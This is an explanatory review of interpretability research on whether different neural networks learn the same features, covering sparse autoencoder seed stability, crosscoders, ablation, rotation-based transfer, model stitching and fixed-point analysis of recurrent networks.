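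Only 30% of latents were shared between seeds for dictionaries with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for dictionaries with about 32,000 latents on a layer of Pythia-160M. Adding more seeds only slowly reduced the share of unmatched latents. With nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight.

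Some of the unshared latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test of how well it predicted the latent's activity. Its partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who found this latent in one model but not in another might mistake a difference between two runs of the autoencoder for a difference between the models.

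The 0.7 threshold is far above chance, because two random directions in 768 dimensions almost never have a cosine above 0.2. But it corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so two matched latents may still differ considerably. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) found that removing a latent and removing its match had nearly the same effect on a vision model's output for only 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the setting.

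The rest of the matching criterion can matter even more. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained autoencoders with three different seeds on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48% of latents had a decoder direction with a similarity above 0.7 to one in another dictionary, but fewer than 2% passed Paulo and Belrose's test, which also uses the encoder.

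Jedryszek and Crook also tried to reduce seed dependence by penalising large weights in the autoencoder. On Pythia-70M, this raised the strictly shared fraction of live latents from under 2% to about 35%. But most latents died, meaning their weights shrank to almost nothing. In one example, only 1,699 of 16,384 remained. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than the fraction did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit came from reducing the dictionary to a suitable size, but they did not check whether an ordinary autoencoder with a small dictionary would do equally well.

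### Why subspaces recur when single features do not

With only two autoencoders, a researcher can't tell whether a latent found in one but not the other is usually absent or was missing only by chance. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one reference autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders contained a match.

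About 52% of the latents were *stable*, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs. About 10% were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5%. The average reappearance rate was 75%, far above Paulo and Belrose's figures, but this test did not use the encoder, and the network and dictionary size were also different. Best match and one-to-one assignment gave almost the same results here.

Stable latents accounted for most of the useful signal. The researchers removed some stable latents from the reconstruction and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable latents were active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). Removing the unstable latents made the reconstruction only slightly worse and did little harm to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the real activations. Removing the stable latents did much more damage to both. Automatically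 generated descriptions of unstable latents often referred to fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% for stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1%, compared with 32.0% for stable latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues propose a geometric reason for the instability. If many features lie in a single plane within the space of activations, different sets of directions can describe the points in that plane about equally well, just as a map can use north and east as its axes, or north-east and south-east. Two autoencoders may then learn different directions that cover the same plane, so the plane recurs even though no single latent does.

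They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Twenty of the features lay in one plane, and these reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every autoencoder. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable latents.

The evidence from GPT-2 is more indirect. Unstable latents had an effective dimension of 59% to 65% of the whole space, compared with about 80% for stable ones, and the main directions of the unstable latents in one run also described those in other runs well. This fits the explanation, but even a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of the variance, so much overlap was likely anyway. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

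More training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of autoencoder had a larger effect. The main experiment used a *TopK* autoencoder, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents (64 here). An older design, which penalises the total activation instead, had only 0.3% unstable latents with about the same number active, but it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Choosing the most accurate autoencoder may therefore make a comparison between networks less reliable.

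Measuring stability can also reveal failures that automated descriptions don't. When the researchers trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few of the latents were stable, but automated descriptions of the latents could still score well. A plausible description of a latent is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the feature.

### Reading agreement between models against agreement within one

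Because of seed dependence, the stability ceiling for a comparison of two models is the agreement between two autoencoders on one model. A simple calculation shows how to use it. Suppose that network B has a fraction *u* of network A's features, and that each autoencoder finds any given feature with probability *r*. A feature found once in A will then appear in a second autoencoder on A with probability *r*, and in an autoencoder on B with probability *u* × *r*. Dividing one by the other gives

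*u* = (agreement between A and B) / (agreement between two autoencoders on A)

If 24% of latents match between the networks and 30% match between two autoencoders trained on network A, the estimate is 0.24/0.30, or 80%. The 24% alone would make the networks appear to have little in common.

Both figures must come from the same matching method. Directions in two separately trained networks are not comparable, so the researcher has to correlate activations. The formula also assumes that all features are equally easy to find, which Gerasimov and colleagues' results contradict. Easily found features dominate both figures, so if they are also the most universal, the ratio will overstate the share of all features that the networks have in common.

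*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used reference levels of this kind to compare two language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Pythia is a transformer, which can access earlier tokens directly, while Mamba carries a running summary of the text forward from token to token. Both were trained on the same text collection and split text into the same tokens. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 24,576 latents after every layer of each model, then calculated each Pythia latent's best-match correlation on 1 million tokens.

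| Where the matches for Pythia's latents came from | Average best-match correlation |
|---|---|
| A second set of autoencoders on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| A Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Compared with the reference levels, the score of 0.74 suggests little difference between the architectures. Retraining the autoencoders accounts for 0.19 of the shortfall from a perfect score. Changing the model's seed lowers the average by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.02 more. When Wang and colleagues matched individual neurons instead of latents, they found almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba.

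The small gap of 0.02 may slightly understate the effect of architecture. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so a search through all of Mamba's latents offers twice as many chances of a good match. The comparison also used only one alternative Pythia seed, so the normal variation between seeds is uncertain.

The average also hides large differences between features. The best matches, with correlations near 1, were mostly simple latents that responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. More complex latents usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and most latents with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear meaning. Two models can be expected to share a latent for a particular token, since the token is already in the input. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted each latent's correlation with the other Pythia model from its correlation with Mamba, to cancel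 the effect of complexity. For more than 60% of latents, the difference was close to zero.

That is good evidence that most of the features these autoencoders can find don't depend on which of the two architectures is used. Both models were trained on the same data, so the result can't show that the features are independent of it. Wang and colleagues also caution that autoencoders may miss rare features, and that these might differ more between the models.

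### One dictionary for two models

Training a separate autoencoder for each model leaves the researcher to match the dictionaries afterwards. A *crosscoder* avoids this by learning one dictionary for both. Each latent has a single activation for each token but two decoder directions, one for each model. Training minimises

(reconstruction error in model A) + (reconstruction error in model B)

while limiting how many latents can be active. Researchers then compare the lengths of each latent's two directions. If the direction in model B is close to zero, the latent appears to be exclusive to model A.

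This objective favours shared latents. Suppose there is room for one more active latent. It could encode a property present in both models and reduce the error by 3 units in each, or a property present only in model A and reduce A's error by 5. The crosscoder will learn the shared property because it reduces the total error by 6, even though the other would reduce A's error more. A latent that mainly helps reconstruct A can also keep a short direction in B if this reduces B's error at all.

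In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) changed the crosscoder design by dividing the dictionary into three parts before training. One part can reconstruct only model A's activations, another only model B's, and the third can reconstruct both. Latents in A's part receive no training signal from errors in reconstructing B, so training does not push them to become shared.

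Jiralerspong and Bricken first tried this *dedicated feature crosscoder* on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 2.5% were exclusive to each model. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. With every design they tested, exclusive concepts emerged later in training than shared ones, which supports the view that the training objective favours shared concepts. But the new design usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts wrongly labelled as exclusive, and others corresponded to no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this acceptable in a safety audit, where overlooking a dangerous difference is worse than investigating a false alarm. For someone estimating how many features are universal, the extra false positives would outweigh the better recovery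 of exclusive concepts.

They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, reserving 5% of the dictionary for exclusive latents. No list shows which features are truly exclusive in real models, so the researchers devised an exclusivity score. They used a separately trained linear map to translate a latent's direction into the other model's activation space. They then added the direction to each model's activations as it generated text, and a language model rated how similar the effects were. Latents from the reserved parts had the maximum exclusivity score more often than the 500 most one-sided latents for each model in a standard crosscoder. However, a shared feature would also look exclusive if the linear map translated it badly.

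One latent exclusive to Qwen controlled whether its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party line, and one exclusive to Llama made it assert American superiority. In a second comparison, the method found a latent in GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals on copyright grounds, which the researchers hadn't known to look for. The other model in each comparison may still have the concept. Llama, for example, may represent the Party's positions without having a corresponding direction that affects its behaviour in the same way.

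Most of the latents in the reserved parts, however, did not reflect any meaningful difference in behaviour. This is partly because the crosscoder's design lets it fill the reserved space even if the models do not differ that much. The results also varied between runs. Across five crosscoders with different seeds or reserved shares, the Party latent appeared every time and the American one four times, while latents for narrower Chinese political themes appeared in only two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method as a first screening and testing each candidate separately.

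A different training penalty can create the opposite artefact. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) examined crosscoders that compared a language model with a version of it tuned for conversation. With a penalty on total activation, 3,176 latents seemed exclusive to the tuned model, but most of them were not. A hard limit on the number of active latents largely avoided this problem.

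Matching features is harder when the two models differ in design. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared two small five-layer language models trained on the same billion tokens. One was a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and the other was a conventional *dense* model. A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. The researchers concluded that the standard objective overestimates shared structure.

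The conclusion may be right, but the cosines are weak evidence for it because the models were trained separately, so the same feature could easily lie along unrelated directions in each. The researchers then switched to a design in which some latents must have the same direction in both models. That makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned version, but it is an odd requirement for separately trained models, since there is no reason to expect their axes to correspond.

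With this design, they counted 910 latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared. They interpret this as suggesting that the mixture-of-experts model learns fewer, more specialised features. But the cut-offs were generous. A latent counted as exclusive to one model even if its direction in the other was up to 60% as long, and the latents did not form three clear groups that would justify these cut-offs. They also did not compare two dense models trained from different seeds, which might have given equally lopsided counts.

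## Testing whether matched features do the same work

Suppose two language models each have a unit that responds to commas, and the units' activations correlate at 0.95. One model might use its unit to predict the next item in a list, and the other might use its unit to predict the start of a new clause. The correlation wouldn't reveal this difference, because it only measures how closely the units' activations match. To find out what a feature does, researchers have to change it and see how the network's output changes.

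### Ablation

The simplest intervention is *ablation*, which removes a unit by fixing its activation at zero or at its average value. The test for a matched pair of units has five steps.

1. Run both networks on the same inputs and record their outputs.
2. Remove the matched unit from each network and run the inputs again.
3. Measure how much each output changed. For language models, researchers often use the *KL divergence*, Σ P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)), where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of the next token x before and after the removal. It is zero if nothing changed.
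4. Repeat with random units from the same layer that are active about as often and as strongly.
5. Check whether the removal affects the same inputs in both networks.

The random units show how much damage removing any unit of that kind would do. Comparing the effects input by input matters because two units can have the same average effect while doing different jobs. Removing the comma unit might raise the first model's error by 0.30 in lists and 0.02 before clauses, with the figures reversed in the second model. If both contexts are equally common, the average increase is 0.16 in each model.

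In the small GPT-2, Nandan and colleagues found that setting all the universal neurons to zero at once did far more damage than doing the same to all the others. Only about 5% of the neurons were universal, yet zeroing the rest changed the predictions very little. The difference held at all three stages of training and with looser and stricter thresholds for universality. When they zeroed the universal neurons one layer at a time, the first layer had by far the largest effect.

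Taken at face value, this means that GPT-2 hardly needs 95% of its neurons, which is surprising enough that someone should repeat the experiment. For comparison, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* reports that replacing the output of any one of Pythia-70m's six blocks with its average raised the prediction error from 3.1 to more than 8. (That is a different model, and a block contains other components besides neurons.)

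The GPT-2 experiment also lacked a matched control. Nandan and colleagues do not report choosing control neurons that, like the universal ones, were usually inactive but occasionally very active. Even with a better control, the experiment would show only that universal neurons matter within each copy, because it did not compare the effect of removing a neuron with the effect of removing its partner.

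*Polymorphism Is Rotation* includes such a comparison, but for components larger than single neurons. The researcher trained five very small transformers to read sequences of brackets and report each bracket's type, the nesting depth and whether the sequence was still valid. Each model has ten components: eight attention heads, which move information between tokens, and two layers of neurons. All five models behaved almost identically. But after the researcher aligned the other four with the first, the damage from removing each component in the first model correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 with the damage from removing its counterpart in each of the others.

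A correlation across ten components is very imprecise (for a value of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.9), and the alignment may have paired some heads wrongly. Still, the result suggests that networks can behave alike while relying on their corresponding parts to different degrees.

Ablation can miss a unit's role when another unit can supply the same information, because removing only one of them does little. Setting a unit to zero can also exaggerate its role, because zero may be a value that the unit never normally takes. The later layers then receive activations unlike any in training, and the output may change for that reason alone.

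### Transfer

A *transfer* test carries an intervention from one network to another.

1. Run both networks on the same inputs and fit a map, usually a rotation, from the first network's activations to the second's.
2. Find a direction that changes the first network's behaviour. A common choice is a *steering vector*, such as the average activation for positive sentences minus the average for negative ones, which researchers add to the activations while the model runs.
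3. Apply the map to this direction, add the result to the second network's activations, and check whether its behaviour changes in the same way.
4. Compare the effect with those of the unmapped direction, a random direction of the same length, and a steering vector made in the second network itself.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* proposes that a single rotation aligns networks trained from different seeds. If so, one matrix multiplication should carry features from one network to another. The paper's largest test used nine seeds of Pythia-70m, which has 71 million parameters. At different layers, the researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on one seed's activations and applied it to the other seeds, before and after rotating their activations to match the first seed's.

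| Test on Pythia-70m | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance that the autoencoder explains | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation between a latent's activity in the two models | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Latents with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

A negative share of variance means that the reconstruction was worse than always guessing the average activation. In the bracket models, the autoencoder explained 0.976 to 0.990 of the variance after rotation, but it also explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the two models have the same features. Checking whether the latents are active on the same tokens is more informative, and by that test the rotation recovered only part of the match.

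The fitted rotations looked random. For a rotation R in *d* dimensions, ‖R − I‖² = 2*d* − 2 × (the sum of R's diagonal entries), where I is the identity matrix (no rotation). The diagonal of a random rotation sums to about zero, so with 512 dimensions ‖R − I‖ should be about √(2 × 512) = 32. The average for the fitted rotations was 31.99. This is good evidence that the models' axes are unrelated, but not that their features are the same, because the best-fitting rotation between two unrelated sets of activations would also look random.

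Another of the paper's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. When the researcher trained a separate autoencoder on each seed, the decoder directions matched before any rotation, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 in the middle layers. If a random rotation separated the models, the best match among about 4,000 directions should be only about 0.16. The directions may match because the autoencoders started from the same random weights and changed little in training, a possibility the paper does not discuss.

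The abstract says that the rotation also transfers steering vectors, but in the reported experiments the researcher never rotated the vectors before applying them to other seeds. On Pythia-70m, vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers changed the other seeds' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the predictions of the model they came from. These larger changes were probably disruption, because KL divergence measures the size of a change, not whether it was the intended one. One vector, for nesting depth, did transfer cleanly between bracket models, but those models shared fixed output weights for depth. Shared weights like these can make a transfer test succeed even if separate training doesn't lead to the same directions.

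The paper therefore supports only the conclusion that, for small transformers with the same design and training data, a rotation removes much of the difference between seeds. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' finding that more flexible linear maps do only slightly better than rotations. But the rotation result comes from a single paper by one researcher, who did not test larger models or different architectures. Whether a *rotated* intervention has the same effect in another model also remains open.

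Even a carefully fitted rotation can leave real differences behind. Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, trained five networks on handwritten digits until all had arranged the ten classes in a similar, highly regular geometry. They then rotated each network's final classification layer to fit the activations of every other network. On new images, the outputs were still off by about 12% to 19%. From the way a rotated layer responded to each class, Truong and Phan could tell which network it came from in all 20 pairings. (The p-value was 0.0083, the lowest possible with five networks.)

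They distinguish three claims about such a difference: a researcher can detect it, it can be moved into another network, and it keeps influencing that network afterwards. Their experiment supports only the first claim.

### Stitching

*Model stitching* tests whole layers instead of single features. The researcher joins the lower layers of network A to the upper layers of network B through a small linear layer, the stitch. Training changes only the stitch, and the combined network computes

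output = upper layers of B ( stitch ( lower layers of A ( input ) ) )

The test measures how much accuracy drops compared with network B on its own. If the drop is small, researchers have usually concluded that the two representations contain similar information.

Lenc and Vedaldi proposed stitching in 2015 to measure how usable one network's representation is for another, according to *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025). Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak later used it on networks of the same architecture that differed in their seed or training. *Model Stitching* extended it to layers of different shapes and found, unexpectedly, that it could reach high accuracy even from a late layer of one network into a much earlier layer of another.

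Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, show that stitching can succeed even when two networks rely on different features. They made a set of handwritten digits in which each digit always had the same background colour. They trained one network to classify by shape and another by colour, each on images in which the other cue was random. When they stitched the colour network's lower layers to the shape network's upper layers, the combined network was more accurate than the shape network alone, wherever they put the stitch.

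Information about shape could have leaked through the colour network, so the researchers repeated the test with plain patches of colour. These images contained no digits, but the upper layers of a digit classifier still assigned them to the right class 100% of the time. The classifier's accuracy on real digits was 99.0%.

They also tried larger networks. One was trained on Stylized ImageNet, whose pictures have misleading textures, so a network has to rely on shape. Another recognised birds from images of their songs. In another test, they replaced the lower layers' output with random noise that formed one cluster per class.

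| Source of the representation | Upper layers | Stitch before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before the final layer | Accuracy to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet network | Stylized ImageNet network | 58.4% | 61.5% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized ImageNet network | ImageNet network | 10.6% | 17.6% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet network, 10 classes | Birdsong network | 15.4% | 25.0% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
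| Clustered noise | ImageNet network | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 76.1% |

Smith and colleagues suggest that stitching succeeds largely because the representations form well-separated clusters. In the simplest case, each of the ten classes forms a tight cluster, and the cluster centres are linearly independent. A linear map can then send the centres to any ten points, including points that B's upper layers assign to the desired classes. This works regardless of what A used to form the clusters. Consistent with this explanation, accuracy fell when they spread the noise more widely around each centre. They could also stitch a network to itself so that it classified every 7 as an 8.

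Several of these tests depart from normal practice by training the stitch on a task that network B never learned, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. The first experiment with coloured digits followed normal practice, and it still shows that stitching can be unable to distinguish a network that uses shape from one that uses colour. In the larger networks, however, stitching mostly failed at early layers, where the classes are less separated. A failure is also ambiguous, because training may not have found a good stitch. Useful controls include replacing network A with clustered noise and stitching B to itself, which shows how much the extra layer improves accuracy on its own.

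Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter version of model stitching that also tests whether the networks ignore the same differences between inputs.

1. For each training image, start from random noise and adjust it until A's lower layers represent it almost exactly as they represent the original image.
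2. Train the stitch on these artificial images, so that the combined network responds to each one as B does on its own.
3. Test the combined network on ordinary images, and compare its predictions with B's.

Suppose A uses only colour and B uses only shape. An artificial image may have the right colours but no recognisable shape, so B responds to it differently from the original. The stitch then learns the wrong correspondence, so agreement on ordinary images falls. Training the stitch on the correct labels would defeat the purpose, because it would leave out B's own response to the artificial image.

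In tests with small image classifiers, this version told apart networks that relied on different cues, although ordinary stitching had rated them as similar. The results also suggested that networks trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs have less in common with ordinary networks than earlier stitching studies had concluded.

### Identical output, different structure

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks with practically identical outputs but different internal structures. Each network draws a single picture of a skull by taking a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returning its colour. The picture shows the output for every possible input, so the researchers could check the networks' behaviour completely. They could also display each unit's activations as a picture.

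The first network, which generates a picture of a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the networks that generated those pictures, sometimes adding units. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then built a second network with the same architecture, started it from random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

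In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the mouth or make an eye wink, whereas doing so in the trained network produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured*, because it builds one regularity from separate pieces, and *entangled*, because parts that should be independent interfere with one another. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations.

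A rotation does not seem to explain the difference. Changing many weights at once along random directions still produced meaningful variations of the evolved skull, but not of the trained one. Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results. Identical behaviour, even on every possible input, therefore does not guarantee similar internal structure.

The comparison does not establish that gradient descent caused the difference. The evolved network also grew gradually, had no fixed target and descended from networks whose pictures people had selected, often for their symmetry. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same kind of evolutionary algorithm produced much larger networks than the originals when given Picbreeder images as fixed targets. They take this as a hint that the open-ended search mattered more than the algorithm.

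Generalizing to large models is more speculative, because a network that draws one skull gains little from representing symmetry in general, while a language model's training data contains the same regularities in millions of contexts, so it may benefit from a shared mechanism. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on many skulls to see whether its representation becomes more unified, but they have not done so.

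Their own evidence on large models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They call this "clear evidence" of fracture, which is too strong, because a model with a single mechanism for addition could also fail if it misread the numbers or the question in one context. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, which could mean that its representation was more unified or that its training data covered more cases.

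The cited studies of internal mechanisms are more relevant. One found that a model trained on Othello games tracks the board with many narrow rules, and another found that language models often do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb. These findings make fractured representations in large models plausible, but don't show how common they are or whether a different training method would avoid them.

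## Comparing dynamics in recurrent networks

A *recurrent neural network* processes a sequence one step at a time. Its activations at each step depend on the current input and the previous step's activations, so they can carry information about earlier inputs. Two recurrent networks can therefore differ in how their activations change over time, as well as in the activations themselves.

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) compared thousands of recurrent networks in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They concluded that different architectures often solve a task with the same underlying dynamics.

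### Fixed points, saddles and linearisation

A network's *state* is the list of all its activations at one moment. Training produces a rule F that turns the current state h and input x into the next state:

h(next) = F(h, x)

In the simplest, or "vanilla", recurrent network, F takes weighted sums of the state and the input, adds constants, and often applies tanh, a function that maps any number to one between −1 and 1.

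A *fixed point* is a state that F leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. To find fixed points, researchers start from many different states and adjust each one to minimise

q(h) = ½ ‖F(h, x) − h‖²

which is zero at a fixed point. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, traces this approach to Sussillo and Barak. Researchers usually also accept states where q is merely very small, because the network hardly moves away from them during the task.

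An illustrative network has a single unit and follows the rule h(next) = tanh(2h + 3x). Without input, it has fixed points at −0.96, 0 and 0.96. *Linearisation* replaces the curve near each fixed point with a straight line, whose slope is the factor by which a small displacement grows or shrinks at each step. At 0 the slope is 2, so a displacement of 0.01 becomes 0.02 and then 0.04, and the fixed point is unstable. At 0.96 and −0.96 the slope is about 0.17, so a small displacement soon disappears, and these fixed points are stable.

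This network can store one bit. If its state is 0.96 and a single input of −1 arrives, the next three states are about −0.80, −0.92 and −0.95. The state then settles at −0.96 and stays there without further input.

With many units, a table called the *Jacobian* replaces the slope. It gives the effect of a small change in each unit on every unit at the next step. Displacements from a fixed point may shrink in some directions and grow in others. A fixed point where both happen is a *saddle point*. The state can approach it along a shrinking direction and leave along a growing one.

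### The grid of networks

In the three-bit memory task, a network has three inputs, each usually 0 but occasionally 1 or −1. It also has three outputs, and each must match the last nonzero value of the corresponding input throughout a trial of 100 steps. The three remembered values have 2³ = 8 possible combinations.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained networks with every combination of four design choices.

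| Design choice | Values |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Vanilla, and three designs with gates that control how much of the state changes at each step (UGRNN, GRU and LSTM) |
| Activation function | tanh, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero |
| Number of units | 64, 128 or 256 |
| Strength of the penalty on large weights | 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001 or 0.01 |

These make 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 96 configurations, each trained with 30 random seeds, for a total of 2,880 networks per task. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each configuration, so that no design did badly merely because the learning rate suited another one.

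### Turning fixed points into a graph

A typical trained network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination, arranged like the corners of a cube. It also had saddle points with one, two or three unstable directions.

Three copies of the one-unit network, side by side, show where such saddles could come from. Each unit has three fixed points, so together they have 3³ = 27. Eight are the stable corners, where no unit is at 0. Another 12 lie in the middle of the cube's edges, with one unit at 0 and therefore one unstable direction. Six lie in the middle of the faces, with two unstable directions, and one lies at the centre, with three. A pulse on one input pushes the state along an edge and past the midpoint, and the state then continues to the next corner by itself. (A trained network spreads the three bits over many units and need not have exactly 27 fixed points.)

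The researchers compared these structures automatically.

1. Find each network's fixed points and use linearisation to check their stability.
2. Start the network 100 times from states close to each fixed point, and record which fixed point it moves to.
3. Put the proportions in a table with a row for each starting point and a column for each destination. The table describes a graph whose arrows show how likely each move is.
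4. Sort the fixed points by the output that the network gives at each, so that the rows and columns of different networks correspond.
5. Subtract one network's table from another's, square the differences, add them up and take the square root.

Suppose a saddle in one network leads to corner A in 52 of the 100 trials and to corner B in 48, while its counterpart in a second network leads to A in 47 and to B in 53. This row contributes √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.07 to the distance, which random variation in 100 trials could easily produce. If the saddle in a third network led to A and C 50 times each, its row would differ from the first network's by 0.69. Stretching or bending the cube would not affect the distance, as long as the same routes connected the same corners.

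### Different geometry, similar fixed points

To compare the networks' geometry, Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the directions in which the activations varied least and then applied canonical correlation analysis. On the three-bit task, the resulting scores grouped the networks by both architecture and activation function, as CKA did. But the groups largely disappeared when they compared the networks' graphs of fixed points. A researcher who saw only the geometric scores could have concluded that each architecture solved the task in its own way.

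A more worrying result came from a task in which the network had to add up one of two noisy inputs and ignore the other. When the researchers gave the same inputs to trained and untrained vanilla networks, trained ReLU networks were on average more similar to *untrained* ReLU networks than to trained tanh networks. The untrained networks couldn't do the task, so the similarity score reflected the activation function more than what the networks had learned.

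However, the fixed points were more universal in some tasks than in others. In the adding task, they formed an approximate line, and the position along it recorded the running total. Their arrangement differed between activation functions but did not depend strongly on architecture. Linearisation showed that vanilla networks accumulated the total along one direction, while gated networks spread it over many. In a third task, generating a sine wave of a requested frequency, neither architecture nor activation function had a clear effect on the arrangement of fixed points.

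### The networks left out

The graph comparison works only if two networks have the same number of fixed points. The researchers therefore discarded networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common one, and they report that these made up less than 10% of the population. The discarded networks were the most likely to have a different solution, so leaving them out makes the population look more uniform.

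This doesn't overturn the main result, because at least 90% of the networks still had the same number of fixed points, which is evidence of a common structure. Some of the discarded networks may also have been normal ones in which the search missed a fixed point. Exceptions scattered across configurations would suggest occasional accidents of training or of the search, but if they came from a few configurations, the structure would depend on design. There could be as many as 288 exceptions among the 2,880 networks, enough to include every seed of nine of the 96 configurations. The result therefore supports the claim that most of these networks share a structure, but not that all of them do.

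### Different solutions under the same settings

In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They trained 400 vanilla networks on each of three tasks, keeping all settings the same except network size, which ranged from 20 to 50 units.

In one task, networks received two pulses, called Ready and Set, between 20 and 50 steps apart, and had to produce a Go pulse after the same interval had passed again. Some networks timed the two intervals with separate paths through the space of states. Others used one path as a countdown. Ready started the countdown at about 50, and Set moved it to the length of the interval. For an interval of 40 steps, the countdown had reached about 10 when Set arrived, and Set moved it back to 40. Both methods worked on the training intervals, but if Set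 came too late, a countdown network produced its Go pulse before Set arrived.

Turner and colleagues classified the solutions by reducing each network's dynamics to a graph that included its responses to unfamiliar inputs. Four types of graph covered 93% of the networks. This is good evidence of diversity, although two of the four types differed only in what happened after the Go pulse, when the task was already over. Architecture influenced the type but didn't determine it. One type was absent from the 400 vanilla networks but was the most common among GRUs, while other types appeared in every architecture they tried.

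The two studies conflict less than they seem to. When Turner and colleagues examined the adding task from the 2019 study, they found that the networks' solutions differed in degree but not in kind. They conjecture that the 2019 tasks produced more agreement between networks because those tasks required an informative output at every moment, whereas their own required one only at the end of a trial.

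That can't be the whole explanation. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms and scored the output during most of each trial. In every network, a distinct population of units produced the slowest rhythm. But the networks differed in how the faster rhythms shared units and in the mechanism for switching between a given pair of rhythms. The task specified only the frequency of the output, not its size or timing, so how tightly a task constrains the output may matter as well as how often it does so.

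### What makes solutions more or less alike

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied the causes of diversity among 3,400 vanilla networks trained on four tasks, including the memory task with different numbers of bits. To compare dynamics, they fitted a linear rule that predicted each network's next state from its recent activity, then measured how far apart two networks' rules were after the rotation or reflection that best aligned them. They compared weights after reordering the units to match as closely as possible. To compare behaviour, they measured how much errors varied between networks when a trial or its delay was twice as long as in training.

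| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty that favours sparse or low-rank weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

*Feature learning* here means how much training changes a network's internal features from the random ones it started with. The researchers held it constant when they varied network size, because larger networks usually change their features less, which can make their dynamics less alike.

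The first row supports the idea that demanding tasks allow fewer solutions, at least at the level of dynamics. The last row complicates the search for universal features, because a penalty chosen by the designer can also create agreement. In a plain-language account of the study under the same title, Huang and Rajan (2026) advise researchers looking for shared mechanisms to use larger networks, penalties or harder tasks. This makes a common mechanism easier to find, but it would be a poor way to test whether the original task requires that mechanism.

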